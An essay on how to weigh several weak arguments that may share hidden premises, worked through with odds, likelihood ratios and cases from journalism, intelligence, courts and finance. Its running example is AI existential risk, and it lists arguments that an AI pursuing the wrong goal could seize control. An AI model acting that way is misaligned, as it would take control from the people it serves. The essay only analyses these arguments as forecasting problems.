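# Combining many weak arguments that may share hidden assumptions

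## What it means for arguments to share an assumption

Forecasters often have several arguments for one conclusion, none of them decisive. How strongly the arguments support the conclusion together depends on how much they rely on the same premises. A *shared assumption* is a premise, stated or unstated, that two or more arguments need, so that they fail together if it is false. Courts, intelligence agencies and banks have all made serious mistakes by overlooking one, and estimates of the risk of catastrophe from artificial intelligence may have the same problem.

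News reporting provides an everyday example. On 15 November 2022 the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, sent an alert that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, a NATO member, and killed two people. The alert relied on one unnamed US intelligence official. According to The Spokesman-Review's *How an anonymous source raised false alarm of Russian strike on Poland*, thousands of outlets received it, and some, including Reuters, repeated it and cited AP. The official was wrong. The missiles most likely came from Ukrainian air defence, and AP issued a correction the next day. Bauder (2022), in *AP fires reporter, reviews sourcing rules after Poland missile-strike error*, reported that AP's rules call for a second source in such cases but allow exceptions. Someone who had seen the AP story in five places had five reports that all depended on one official. Minutes after the alert, Fox News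 also cited a "senior U.S. official", and a viewer could not know whether this was the same person.

Young, Madsen and de-Wit (2024), in *Bayesian Belief Polarization due to Differential Perceptions of Source Independence*, give a numerical example of this kind of case. Suppose that three newspapers each have a 0.2 chance of getting a story wrong, independently of one another. If three people repeat the story from the same paper, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2, but if each has read a different paper, it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008. A listener hears the same three statements either way, but all three are 25 times more likely to be wrong when they come from one paper.

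A forecaster with five arguments that a bank will fail may have five pieces of evidence, or little more than one if all five arguments assume that house prices are about to fall.

### Odds, likelihood ratios and conditional independence

We need a few definitions to say how much more than one. A *probability* is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). The *odds* on an event with probability p are p/(1−p), the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 80% gives odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4:1. A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing assuming that another is true. For example, if it rains on three days in ten overall, but on six in ten of the days that begin cloudy, the probability of rain is 30% and the conditional probability of rain given a cloudy morning is 60%.

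The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of a piece of evidence by how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If a weather service predicts a storm before 80% of stormy days and 20% of calm days, each storm prediction is evidence for a storm with a likelihood ratio of 4. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it (the prior odds) times the likelihood ratio.

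An argument can have a likelihood ratio too, which is how many times more likely an argument this good would be to turn up if the conclusion were true than if it were false. If a forecaster starts at odds of 1:1, an argument with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises the odds to 2:1, or 67%. A second, independent argument of the same strength raises them to 4:1, or 80%, and five such arguments raise them to 32:1, or 97%. (Statisticians often use the logarithm of the odds, the *log odds*, so that they can add instead of multiply. In base 2, each of these arguments adds 1.) But if all five are the same argument in different words, the forecaster should stop at 67%. For most real collections of five such arguments, the right figure is somewhere between 67% and 97%.

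Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only when the pieces of evidence are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once you know whether the hypothesis is true, learning one piece doesn't change how likely the other is. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) gives an example in which two friends, Alex and Jessie, each predict a thunderstorm for tomorrow. Weather forecasts are right 80% of the time, and the friends don't always pass them on accurately. A listener who starts out thinking a storm is 50% likely should raise that to 68% after hearing Alex's prediction. Hearing Jessie's as well should raise it to 82% if Jessie heard a separate forecast, but only to 76% if both friends heard the same one.

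If Jessie heard the same forecast as Alex, her report is still some evidence of a storm, because it makes it more likely that Alex reported the forecast correctly. But twenty more friends who had heard that forecast could at most convince the listener that it predicted a storm. Forecasts are right 80% of the time, so these reports can't justify more than 80% confidence in a storm.

Sharing a forecast is a problem because it makes the friends more likely to be wrong together. Agreement alone isn't a problem. Friends with separate forecasts also agree more often than they would by chance, because good forecasts tend to match the weather. Suppose that no storm is coming. With the example's numbers, a friend with a separate forecast wrongly predicts one 32% of the time, whatever the other friend has said. If the friends share a forecast and Alex has wrongly predicted a storm, the chance that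 Jessie does the same rises to 50%.

### Three structures

Arguments can fit together in different ways, and overlooking a shared assumption does different damage in each.

One arrangement is a set of separate arguments for the same conclusion. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published one such set, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. Treating overlapping arguments as independent usually overstates their combined strength, as with the five arguments whose joint support should have stopped at 67%. A commenter on the piece on the forum LessWrong said a survey should not ask readers for a likelihood ratio for each argument, because the ratios are not conditionally independent and so can't simply be multiplied.

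Overlap can occasionally make the combined evidence stronger. Pilditch and colleagues describe a result about measuring devices of uncertain quality. Other things equal, two positive readings from different devices are stronger evidence than two from the same device. But repeated positive readings from one device also make it more likely that the device is not just producing noise, and sometimes this effect outweighs the benefit of using different devices.

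A *conjunctive argument*, or chain, depends on every step. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) analyses one with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The probability of a chain is the probability of the first step, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. If the steps tend to occur together, multiplying their unconditional probabilities gives too low a figure. The second premise in that paper is a conditional, which avoids this error as long as whoever estimates its probability actually supposes that the first premise is true. Whether people can do this over many steps is the main point of dispute about the "multiple-stage fallacy", a term from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk.

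Such a product can be badly wrong, as it was in the English trial of Sally Clark for the murder of her two infants. A medical expert told the court that the chance of two cot deaths (sudden, unexplained infant deaths) in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million, a figure he got by squaring an estimate for one such death. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) objected that squaring is valid only if the deaths are independent within a family, and that unknown genetic or environmental factors may well make a second death much more likely after a first. The society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) added that the error almost certainly worked against the defendant.

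Plus Magazine, a mathematics magazine, gives a rough correction: 1 in 1,303 for a first cot death and about 1 in 100 for a second given a first, which makes about 1 in 130,000 for both. Much of the distance from 73 million comes from the different starting figure. Squaring 1 in 1,303 would give about 1 in 1.7 million, so the assumption of independence by itself accounts for a factor of 13. That is quite enough to matter to a jury. (Even a correct figure would not have settled the case. Two murders in one family are also very rare, and what the jury needed, as the Society pointed out, was the relative likelihood of the deaths under each explanation.)

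A *disjunctive argument* gives several routes to one outcome, any of which is enough. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts scenarios in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans into five pathways. In one, nobody intends the killing, and in the other four it is intended by a state, an institution, an individual or an AI. Humanity has to avoid all five. If each of five routes had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance that at least one occurred would be 41%. If all five occurred when a single condition held, and none occurred otherwise, the chance would be 10%. Ignoring dependence therefore overstates the chance that at least one route occurs, unless the routes tend to exclude each other, when it understates that chance.

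The errors for chains and for alternative routes both come from wrongly assuming independence. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, imagine two bonds, each with a 10% chance of default. A bank puts them in one fund and sells two claims on it. The safer claim fails only if both bonds default; the riskier one fails if either does. If defaults are independent, the safer claim fails 1% of the time and the riskier one 19% of the time. If the bonds always default together, both claims fail 10% of the time. An investor who assumed independence in that case would think the safer claim a tenth as likely to fail as it is, and the riskier one nearly twice as likely. Banks sold huge amounts of securities of this general design before the 2008 financial crisis, many with the highest credit rating. According to Coval and colleagues, the discovery that these securities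 were far riskier than advertised was at the core of the crisis.

Real cases mix these structures. The first of AI Impacts' ten arguments is itself a chain: people will build AI systems that pursue goals of their own, will fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and will make the systems competent enough to achieve them. The argument both gives a reason to expect the catastrophe and describes a route by which it could happen. A forecaster has to decide whether to count it as evidence or as a route, because forecasters multiply odds for separate pieces of evidence but not for separate routes.

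### How assumptions come to be shared

Arguments can share a premise, a source of information, or a habit of thought. All three kinds of sharing contributed to the US intelligence agencies' conclusion, before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, that Iraq had biological and chemical weapons. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) called that conclusion "dead wrong" and traced how the agencies reached it.

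The common source was an Iraqi chemical engineer with the codename Curveball. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from him about mobile plants for making biological weapons. He was talking to a foreign intelligence service, which would not let the Americans question him directly, and the CIA later concluded that he had made the story up. Analysts at the time thought that three other informants, with one report each, had corroborated him. One later took his statement back. The CIA had already judged another to be a fabricator, but his report came back into use because nobody had formally recalled it. The commission wanted analysts to be able to "distinguish corroboration from repetition", but for most CIA reporting they could not tell from the reports whether a series came from several informants or from one informant several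 times.

The assessments of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons shared a premise. A senior analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been drifting towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Then Curveball's reports on biological weapons arrived, and the analysts reasoned that if Iraq was making and hiding biological weapons, it was probably making and hiding chemical ones too. Anyone who read the two assessments side by side would have seen two findings that each appeared to support a general picture of Iraqi rearmament, but confidence in the chemical finding had come largely from the biological one.

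The habit of thought is harder to identify, because it need not appear as a step in anyone's argument. The agencies had underestimated Iraq's weapons before the 1991 Gulf War and were determined not to do so again. They came to treat missing evidence as a sign of successful concealment. When satellite images from 2001 contradicted Curveball, analysts blamed the discrepancy on Iraqi deception. Sharing more information between agencies would not have fixed this because, in the commission's words, "most analysts were thinking the same thing". One could state the habit as a premise ("Iraq is hiding its weapons") and test it like any other, but somebody has to notice it first, which is hard for people who all have the habit.

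Young and colleagues add that sources may also share a motive, such as spreading a party line, or copy each other. These cases can look alike from outside. In an example from Pilditch and colleagues, three people who give the same report may have used the same evidence, conferred with each other, or had the same training, and you can't tell which from their agreement alone.

### Why AI risk is a hard case

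*Existential catastrophe* usually means human extinction or some comparably permanent loss. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent loss of human influence over the future. A meteorologist can measure the dependence between two forecasts by looking up how often both missed on the same day, but none of these catastrophes has happened, so a forecaster has to judge dependence from the content of the arguments. Research on present-day systems helps with particular steps in those arguments, but Sienicki and Sienicki note that it does not by itself establish a probability of extinction, and they decline to estimate one. Even a long record does not guarantee a reliable estimate of dependence. The rating agencies had decades of data on corporate defaults, yet Coval and colleagues found that modest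 errors in estimating the risks, including how strongly defaults were correlated, could overturn the agencies' ratings of pooled securities.

Arguments about AI risk also draw on few sources. Sienicki and Sienicki open their case with a small group of earlier works on AI safety by Dario Amodei, Richard Ngo, Dan Hendrycks, Joseph Carlsmith, Stuart Russell and their co-authors. Other people who argue about AI risk have often read the same works, so it is hard to know how much evidence their agreement adds when someone pools their estimates.

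The arguments also have many steps. In one sequence that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, a hazardous use or behaviour of AI has real effects, the effects spread, intervention fails, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and recovery fails. They insist that each transition needs its own argument, but the transitions are not independent, because the same institutions and infrastructure may be responsible for both stopping a disaster and recovering from it. If those institutions are weak, intervention and recovery are likely to fail together, so a forecaster who multiplies separate estimates will underestimate the probability of the whole sequence. The same weakness may also expose the world to misuse, accidents and AI systems with goals of their own. A forecaster who treats these as independent routes to catastrophe will overestimate the probability that at least one occurs.

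## The debate over many weak arguments and one strong one

In 2013 Jonah Sinick, a mathematician who had worked for the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote that he had changed how he answered questions that no clear-cut evidence can settle. He had previously looked for one relatively strong argument on each question, but now preferred to collect many weak ones and see which conclusion they supported overall. The debate that followed has continued for more than a decade, mostly on blogs and LessWrong, often with AI risk as the example. Participants rely largely on reasoning and personal experience, and offer very little data.

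### Sinick's case for weak arguments

Sinick ran into trouble with his old method when he considered whether reducing AI risk was a good use of charitable money. He tried to build a single argument that would answer the question. It depended on several inputs, including what kind of AI people would build by default, and his conclusions kept changing as new evidence came in. Some people he knew did better, in that new evidence supported their existing views more often than his. They gave many arguments, some of which he thought too weak to mention, and took whatever position the arguments collectively supported.

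His main example is the claim that majoring in a quantitative subject raises earnings, on average, for students who could go either way. He gives six arguments and answers each.

| Argument for the claim | Why it is weak |
|---|---|
| Graduates in quantitative subjects earn more. | They may have started with more ability or better-connected families. |
| Outside medicine, law and management, the most obvious high-paying jobs are in finance and software, which need quantitative skills. | School mathematics may be enough for those jobs, and strict grading could keep a student out of medical or law school. |
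| Quantitative subjects attract intelligent students, so a degree in one signals intelligence to employers. | Students can signal intelligence in other ways, and strict grading may lower their marks. |
| Quantitative subjects measure performance more objectively, so students get more practice at testing their beliefs. | Earnings may depend more on social connections than on intellect. |
| Conventional wisdom supports the claim. | Conventional wisdom is often wrong, and here it probably comes from the correlation in the first argument. |
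| Sinick's clever friends enjoy attacking conventional wisdom, and he has never heard them attack this. | They can only attack so many things. |

To explain why six weak arguments can justify confidence, Sinick supposes that the counterarguments have a 50% chance of defeating each argument, independently of the rest. The chance that they defeat all six is then 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. He settles on about 90% confidence rather than 98% because the counterarguments overlap (the point about strict grading appears twice). Another problem is that the calculation gives only the chance that at least one argument survives, and a weak argument that survives is still weak. Conventional wisdom, for example, can be real evidence for a claim that turns out to be false.

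Sinick thought that a view resting on one relatively strong argument was unstable for two reasons. Someone who merges all the evidence into one argument loses track of the separate lines of evidence, so a new objection forces them to rethink the whole argument. They also tend to leave out evidence that doesn't fit, such as the silence of the contrarian friends. Neither problem would matter much if the strong argument were very likely to be right, but Sinick believed that outside mathematics and the hard sciences, arguments are often much weaker than they look.

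His second example, the physicist Roger Penrose's unusual views about consciousness, was less successful. Sinick had several fairly strong arguments against these views, but thought he should still give some weight to the fact that great physicists are often right. A commenter replied that Penrose is simply wrong, and that a method is suspect if the example chosen to promote it shows it making someone more sympathetic to a mistake. Another pointed out that it can be correct to raise a tiny probability a little even when the claim is false. Sinick conceded that the example illustrated a different principle, that one shouldn't treat weak evidence as worthless. The weak arguments taken together also count against Penrose's views.

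### Objections and replies

One commenter argued that relying on many weak arguments makes motivated reasoning a bigger danger, because anyone can think of several weak reasons for a view they like and ignore the weak reasons against it, whereas wanting a conclusion doesn't make a rigorous argument for it any easier to find. Sinick answered that he had never meant people to pick a side first. He wanted them to list weak arguments for and against, ask opponents for theirs when the stakes are high, and compare the lists. If the claim is true, he expected the arguments to tend to favour it. Another commenter doubted this, because the number of arguments people find for a claim may depend more on whether they believe it than on whether it is true. One suggestion in the discussion was to write down four to eight things you would expect to see if the claim were true before looking for them, which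 gives a motivated person less freedom.

A person's surroundings also affect which arguments they hear. In the first commenter's example, someone who lives among Blues hears many weak arguments for Blue positions and few for Green ones. If they count arguments, Blue wins regardless of the merits. They would do better to compare the best Blue argument they have heard with the best Green one. Sinick's advice to compare lists doesn't solve this by itself, since the Green list is short because the person lives among Blues, whether or not the Greens are right. Asking Greens for their arguments helps if the person can find some who argue well.

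The same commenter worried that many arguments may have a hidden dependence on one research group, method or assumption. For example, someone who knows little about nutrition and reads one book on low-carbohydrate diets comes away with many arguments for them, but anything that lowered the reader's trust in the author would weaken every argument at once.

Sinick accepted selection and dependence as serious weaknesses, and gave a good example. An investor is considering a startup. The sector is growing, the investor's colleagues like it, the investor's own assessment is favourable, and impressive people are moving into it. A bubble would explain all four observations, because it would cause the growth, mislead the colleagues, bias the investor's own judgement and attract the talent. The observations are about as likely in a bubble as in a healthy market, so even together they do little to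 help the investor distinguish the two. Sinick's remedy was to use both methods together, which is sensible but leaves open how far the investor should discount the four reasons to invest.

Sinick had better answers to two other objections. One was that a list hides whether a case is conjunctive or disjunctive, and so how much losing one premise weakens it. He agreed, but said it is often hard to tell which structure a case has, so people who look for one strong argument have less of an advantage here than they might think. The other was that nobody can keep track of so many considerations. He thought people could manage four to eight without much difficulty, and that this was often enough.

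### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky drew a related distinction in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, which GiveWell published in 2014. He listed Sinick's idea among those that overlapped with his. *Sequence thinking* means making a decision with one model of the world. You break the decision into questions, make your best guess on each, and accept the conclusion that follows. *Cluster thinking* means looking at the decision from several perspectives and weighing the conclusions they lead to, while limiting how much an uncertain perspective can count.

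Sequence thinkers and cluster thinkers can consider the same facts and still disagree. In Karnofsky's example, Charity A vaccinates children and Charity B does research that might make it slightly more likely that humans eventually colonise space. A sequence thinker estimates the lives saved per dollar for each charity and then discounts the estimates. Charity A's estimate falls by 50% twice, which leaves a quarter of it. Charity B's falls by 95% because the calculation is speculative, by 75% because of doubts about the organisation, by 80% because experts prefer A, and by 95% because charities like A have a better record, which leaves 1/8,000 of it. The sequence thinker still prefers B if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times A's, which is quite possible when the benefit is a vast future civilisation. A cluster thinker treats B's huge estimate as one uncertain point in its favour,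 and prefers A because the quality of the organisation, the experts' views and the track record all favour it.

The cap can be so strict that a cluster thinker gives a very uncertain case for animal welfare the same weight whether it implies that the cause is 10 or 100,000 times as promising as global poverty.

Karnofsky caps the weight partly because one bad step can ruin a model. The economist Robin Hanson listed ten propositions that together imply that he should sign up for cryonics (freezing the body after death in the hope of revival), and gave each a probability of 50–80%. If the right figure for one of them is 1 in 100,000, or if Hanson missed a condition that unlikely, his combined probability is far too high. Successful forecasting systems usually combine several models, and if one component gave an answer ten billion times larger than the others, the programmers would suspect a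 bug. Adjusting the numbers within the model isn't enough, because the same fallible person chooses the adjustments. Similarly, a drunk person with a clever argument for jumping from a height should refuse to jump instead of trying to estimate how much the drink has distorted the argument.

Even so, Karnofsky thinks sequence thinking is in shorter supply than cluster thinking. Sequence thinking puts assumptions where other people can criticise them, helps correct the common tendency to ignore differences of scale, and produces ideas that conventional wisdom would suppress. He admits that he was slow to accept several ideas he now considers extremely important, including some views about global catastrophic risks, because they looked like naive chains of logic and he hadn't realised how much work had gone into them. He recommends sequence thinking for exploring a question and cluster thinking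 for the final choice between options.

But he defends cluster thinking as a way to make decisions, and it can lead someone to choose Charity A without settling how likely space colonisation is. It is less useful to a forecaster, who has to produce a probability.

Robert Wiblin objected in the comments that a cap makes people insensitive to scale. If scientists discovered that the universe was 10²² times larger than anyone thought, a cluster thinker who had already given space colonisation the maximum score for potential impact would not change their decision. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking, but in the cases that matter most. Karnofsky disagreed, and said that leaving the decision unchanged could be quite rational.

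### The case for one strong argument

Richard Ngo's *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) is more suspicious of large collections of arguments. After a conference that year, Ngo counted six different arguments for working on AI safety:

- An AI that maximises the wrong goal would seize control.
- Nobody knows how to make an AI pursue the goal its designers intend.
- Economic competition would hand power to AI systems whose decisions people can't follow.
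- No human's values are safe to put in charge of the far future.
- People could misuse AI or make disastrous mistakes with it.
- AI will have such large effects that it is worth trying to influence them.

Ngo accepts that more arguments generally make a conclusion more likely. But weak arguments are easy to make up, and a single strong one can outweigh them all. He treats the growing number of arguments as weak evidence against their quality, because members of a field who keep their conclusion but change their reasons may be defending something they already wanted to believe. A commenter replied that many of the arguments had appeared in early discussions of AI safety but people had not written them up as clearly, which would mean that the reasons changed less than they seemed to.

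Ngo also offers a counterexample, which he credits to Beth Barnes. Before nuclear weapons were developed, people could have worried that governments would use them deliberately, that they would go off by accident, that the chain reaction would be much larger than expected, or that they would destabilise politics. The overall concern of a movement with such varied motives would have been reasonable, even though the movement might have looked confused. The four worries are separate routes to harm, so ruling out the oversized chain reaction would have left the other three intact, although all four assumed that people could build a bomb.

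The six arguments about AI, as Ngo states them, all assume that people will build AI with roughly human abilities or better, so someone who rejected that premise would have to reject all six. Ngo calls them distinct because a person can believe any one of them without believing the others.

Two of Sinick's commenters also defended strong arguments. One said that physicists establish a discovery with a couple of strong results, not by adding up many small hints. The other expected anyone in a debate who had a strong argument to use it and leave out the weak ones, so a speaker who offers only weak arguments probably has nothing better. Sinick replied to the first that false positions often have apparently strong evidence too, and that on many questions all the evidence is weak. The second commenter's inference doesn't help on those questions either, because neither side has a strong argument.

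### The average, the best or the worst

Listeners may judge a conclusion by the average quality of the arguments for it instead of adding the arguments up. Kokotajlo (2023) passed on this claim from Ronny Fernandez in *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments*. Fernandez then revised it, saying that people probably go by the worst argument, or by the best if they like the speaker. He was thinking of AI risk. If concern about it became a popular movement, its supporters would make many poor arguments, and the public might find the other side more reasonable even if the best arguments for concern were very good.

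These rules give very different answers. Suppose someone starts at even odds and hears three independent arguments with likelihood ratios of 4, 2 and 1.5. Multiplying the ratios gives odds of 12:1, or a probability of 92%. The best argument alone gives 80% and the worst gives 60%. Averaging all three on the log odds scale gives 70%, so a listener who averages ends up less convinced than if they had heard only the best argument.

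Kokotajlo had noticed something like this when people asked why he expected advanced AI soon. He would list his reasons, roughly from most to least important, and as soon as he said something dubious, his listeners would make the whole discussion about that. He suspected he would have persuaded more of them with just the top two reasons. A commenter, riceissa, suggested a simpler explanation, that people respond to whatever they have the most thoughts about. We can't tell from anecdotes which explanation is right, but psychologists have tested experimentally whether weak arguments dilute strong ones.

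Kokotajlo, who had earlier concluded that one strong argument beats many weak ones, also asked which rule people *should* use when they have no time for a full calculation. One contributor suggested that the rule should depend on where the arguments come from. Adding them up is right if they are independent and nobody has filtered them, but going by the strongest is safer if they are probably correlated in ways you can't quantify. Averaging is a poor way to judge a conclusion, because slight but genuine evidence for it can lower your confidence. It is, however, a quick way to judge whether a stranger can tell good arguments from bad. The contributor saw no legitimate use for judging by the worst argument.

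People also treat bad arguments for a view as evidence against it. In October 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz's *Bubble Bubble Toil and Trouble* quoted an investor, Charles, who became more confident that AI was not in a bubble, and increased his bet on the market, because he had heard so many terrible arguments that it was and so few good ones. Mowshowitz mostly agreed with the inference, though he would not have invested with borrowed money as Charles did. A commenter objected that every idea, good or bad, attracts poor criticism.

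Masley points out in *The main way I've seen people turn ideologically crazy* (2025) that far more people object to Marxism than know enough economics to say clearly what is wrong with it. A Marxist will therefore hear mostly bad objections, whether Marxism is right or wrong. A bad objection from a random person has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and hearing a hundred of them should not change the Marxist's confidence. Bad objections from the best critics, whom Masley recommends seeking out, would be evidence for Marxism. Whether Charles was right to update depends on which kind of critic he had been listening to.

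### The missing measure of overlap

Five independent arguments with a likelihood ratio of 2 each would outweigh a single opposing argument with a ratio of 10. If the five were one argument in different words, the opposing argument would outweigh them. Which side is right therefore depends on how much the weak arguments overlap, and neither side measures this.

Sinick's 90% implies an estimate of how much his arguments overlap. On his calculation, six independent arguments would give 98%, four would give 94% and three 88%, so at 90% he is treating his six as worth slightly more than three independent ones. He doesn't say how he arrived at this. By his own account, the fifth argument (conventional wisdom) probably comes from the first (the correlation), and the sixth is about his friends' failure to attack the fifth. If those three count as one, four are left. One commenter thought the first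 two arguments weren't independent either, since both concern the high earnings of people with quantitative degrees, which would leave three. Another replied that by this standard no one could ever give independent arguments. Neither had a way to show how much the two arguments overlapped.

Karnofsky had the same problem when he tried to express cluster thinking as a formula that combined models by taking their geometric mean. Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out that the formula could give quite a different answer if someone added a slight variation of a model already in the set. For example, if one model estimates that a project will save 100 lives and another that it will save 1, their geometric mean (the square root of 100 × 1) is 10. Adding a near-copy of the first model raises the mean to about 22, although the copy provides little new information. Cotton-Barratt suggested splitting the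 weight between the near-copies or, better, keeping track of independence. Karnofsky agreed that his simplified model "implicitly assumes independence, which isn't right", and that it exaggerated how much each extra model adds. He suggested using the covariance between models, a measure of how far they vary together, but didn't estimate it for any real case.

Overlap among weak arguments affects how stable a conclusion is, as well as how strongly they support it. Sinick turned to weak arguments because new evidence kept overturning his strong ones. But if the weak arguments share a premise, one discovery can overturn them all. News of a bubble, for example, would overturn all four of the investor's reasons to buy.

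Cluster thinking also makes rationalisation harder to spot. Helen Toner remarked that a cluster thinker who loses one argument and produces another looks very much like someone making excuses, and Karnofsky admitted that he often mistakes one for the other. Nick Beckstead worried about doing this himself. With ten arguments for a view, he could lose one and tell himself that he still had nine. He thought that a good cluster thinker should re-examine the other nine whenever one is seriously weakened. If the objection was to a premise that most of them need, only two or three may still hold.

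## How much overlapping arguments are worth in probability theory

We can use probability theory to calculate how much overlapping arguments are worth, but we must first specify what would happen to them if their shared assumption were false. They might become worthless, or they might still favour the same conclusion. The right discount differs greatly between these cases, as an example with five arguments shows.

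### Five arguments from one spreadsheet

An investor wants to know whether a company is in financial trouble (hypothesis H) and starts at even odds. She gets a leaked spreadsheet in which five figures look bad: cash, debt, sales, costs and unpaid bills. Each figure is an argument for H, but all five arguments depend on the spreadsheet being genuine (assumption A). She gives A a probability of 0.6 whether or not the company is in trouble. In a genuine spreadsheet, each figure has a 75% chance of looking bad if the company is in trouble and a 25% chance if it is not, independently of the other figures.

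She also has to consider what a fake would look like. In the *dummy case*, a fake would be a file of made-up numbers for testing software, and each figure would be as likely to look bad as good. In the *forgery case*, a fake would be made by a rival who wants to harm the company, and every figure in it would look bad.

| | Dummy case | Forgery case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one figure looks bad, if H is true | 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65 | 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.85 |
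| The same, if H is false | 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.55 |
| Likelihood ratio of one argument | 0.65 / 0.35 = 1.86 | 0.85 / 0.55 = 1.55 |
| Five arguments, treated as independent | (0.65 / 0.35)⁵ = 22.1 | (0.85 / 0.55)⁵ = 8.8 |
| Chance that all five look bad, if H is true | 0.6 × 0.75⁵ + 0.4 × 0.5⁵ = 0.1549 | 0.6 × 0.75⁵ + 0.4 × 1 = 0.5424 |
| The same, if H is false | 0.6 × 0.25⁵ + 0.4 × 0.5⁵ = 0.0131 | 0.6 × 0.25⁵ + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4006 |
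| Five arguments, correct likelihood ratio | 11.8 | 1.35 |
| Probability of H, treating them as independent | 96% | 90% |
| Probability of H, correct | 92% | 58% |

The investor has only one spreadsheet, so its five figures are either all genuine or all fake. Multiplying the five ratios is wrong because it treats each figure as if it came from a separate spreadsheet with its own chance of being fake. The correct method is to calculate the probability of five bad figures if the spreadsheet is genuine, and again if it is fake, then average the two probabilities with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

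Treating the arguments as independent does little harm in the dummy case, but in the forgery case it leads the investor to a probability of 90%. The correct probability is 58%, which is lower than the 61% that one bad figure alone would justify.

One contributor to the LessWrong debate thought it safer to go by the single best argument when correlations are unknown. This would work well in the forgery case (61%) but badly in the dummy case (65% instead of 92%). Pilditch and colleagues criticise a formal version of this rule from the study of argumentation, which makes a conclusion exactly as credible as the strongest of several independent arguments for it. Under that rule, thousands of independent witnesses, each slightly less reliable than the best one, would add nothing.

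### When agreement is a bad sign

Five bad figures are also evidence about whether the spreadsheet is genuine. A dummy file would show them only one time in 32, or about 3% of the time, while a genuine file would show them about 12% of the time, averaging over whether the company is in trouble. So in the dummy case, the five bad figures raise the probability of A, that the spreadsheet is genuine, from 60% to 85%. This makes up for some of the strength the arguments lose by overlapping.

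A forgery always shows five bad figures, so in the forgery case the same five figures lower the probability of A from 60% to 15%. The investor should conclude that she is probably looking at a rival's work.

| Bad figures, with no good ones | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of H, dummy case | 65% | 76% | 84% | 92% | 99% |
| Probability of H, forgery case | 61% | 63% | 61% | 58% | 52% |

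In the forgery case, the third bad figure is slight evidence that the company is sound. After two bad figures, a third has a 94% chance of looking bad if the company is sound, because the file is then very probably forged. If the company is in trouble, the chance is 89%, because the file may well be genuine, and a troubled company's genuine figures sometimes look fine.

A figure that points away from H can therefore strengthen the case for H. Suppose four figures look bad and one looks good. In the dummy case, the investor's confidence falls from 92% to 81%. In the forgery case, it rises from 58% to 96%, because a forger would not have left a good figure in, so the file must be genuine. The effect also appears when bias is less complete, as real bias usually is. If each figure in a forgery had a 95% chance of looking bad, five bad figures would give 59% confidence and four out of five would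 give 78%.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows the same effect in its first example, a Roman pot that came from either Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for British clay is wrong 30% of the time. But 1% of pots come from potteries that added the substance the test detects, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. If every test is positive, confidence that the pot is British peaks at about 95% after five tests and falls to about 62% after twenty.

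Gunn and colleagues' second example is an identity parade, in which witnesses try to pick a criminal out of a line of people. Based on earlier experiments, they put the chance that a witness picks the suspect at 52% if the suspect is guilty and 13% if innocent. They assumed that in a badly run parade, every witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. If one parade in a hundred is badly run and the odds of guilt start out even, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% probable. Even if only one parade in ten thousand is badly run, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

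Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law that freed a defendant if all the judges voted to condemn him. The Talmud gives a different reason for the rule, that the court must put off sentencing in the hope of finding new points for the defence. But when all 23 judges on a court agree, a common bias becomes a serious possibility.

### Small doubts and small correlations

Greater confidence in a shared assumption helps less than one might expect. Suppose the investor is 99% sure the spreadsheet is genuine, and a forgery would always show five bad figures. Treating her five arguments as independent would give a likelihood ratio of 213. The correct ratio is 22, because the 1% chance of a forgery is about ten times the chance that a sound company's genuine spreadsheet would show five bad figures.

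Slight correlations between observations matter too. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) deals with process tracing, a way of testing explanations in case studies. In this kind of work, several observations often come from one interview or from documents that quote each other. In the paper's main example, the observations' joint likelihood ratio is 20.67 if they are independent, 13.78 if their correlation is only 0.02, and 2.21 if it is 0.30.

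A second report from the same source can add much less evidence than an independent report would. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) uses a simple model in which a source is right with some probability and each report may then garble what the source said, independently of the other reports. Suppose that each report is right 70% of the time, and that the correlation between two reports being right is 0.5. One report then has a likelihood ratio of 2.33. A second report that agrees raises the ratio to 3.05, whereas an independent one would raise it to 5.44. A third raises it only to 3.19, and no number of agreeing reports can raise it above 3.21. On the log odds scale, the second report adds about a third as much as an independent one, and the third about a twentieth. A copy or paraphrase of an earlier report adds nothing, since it contains no new reading of the source.

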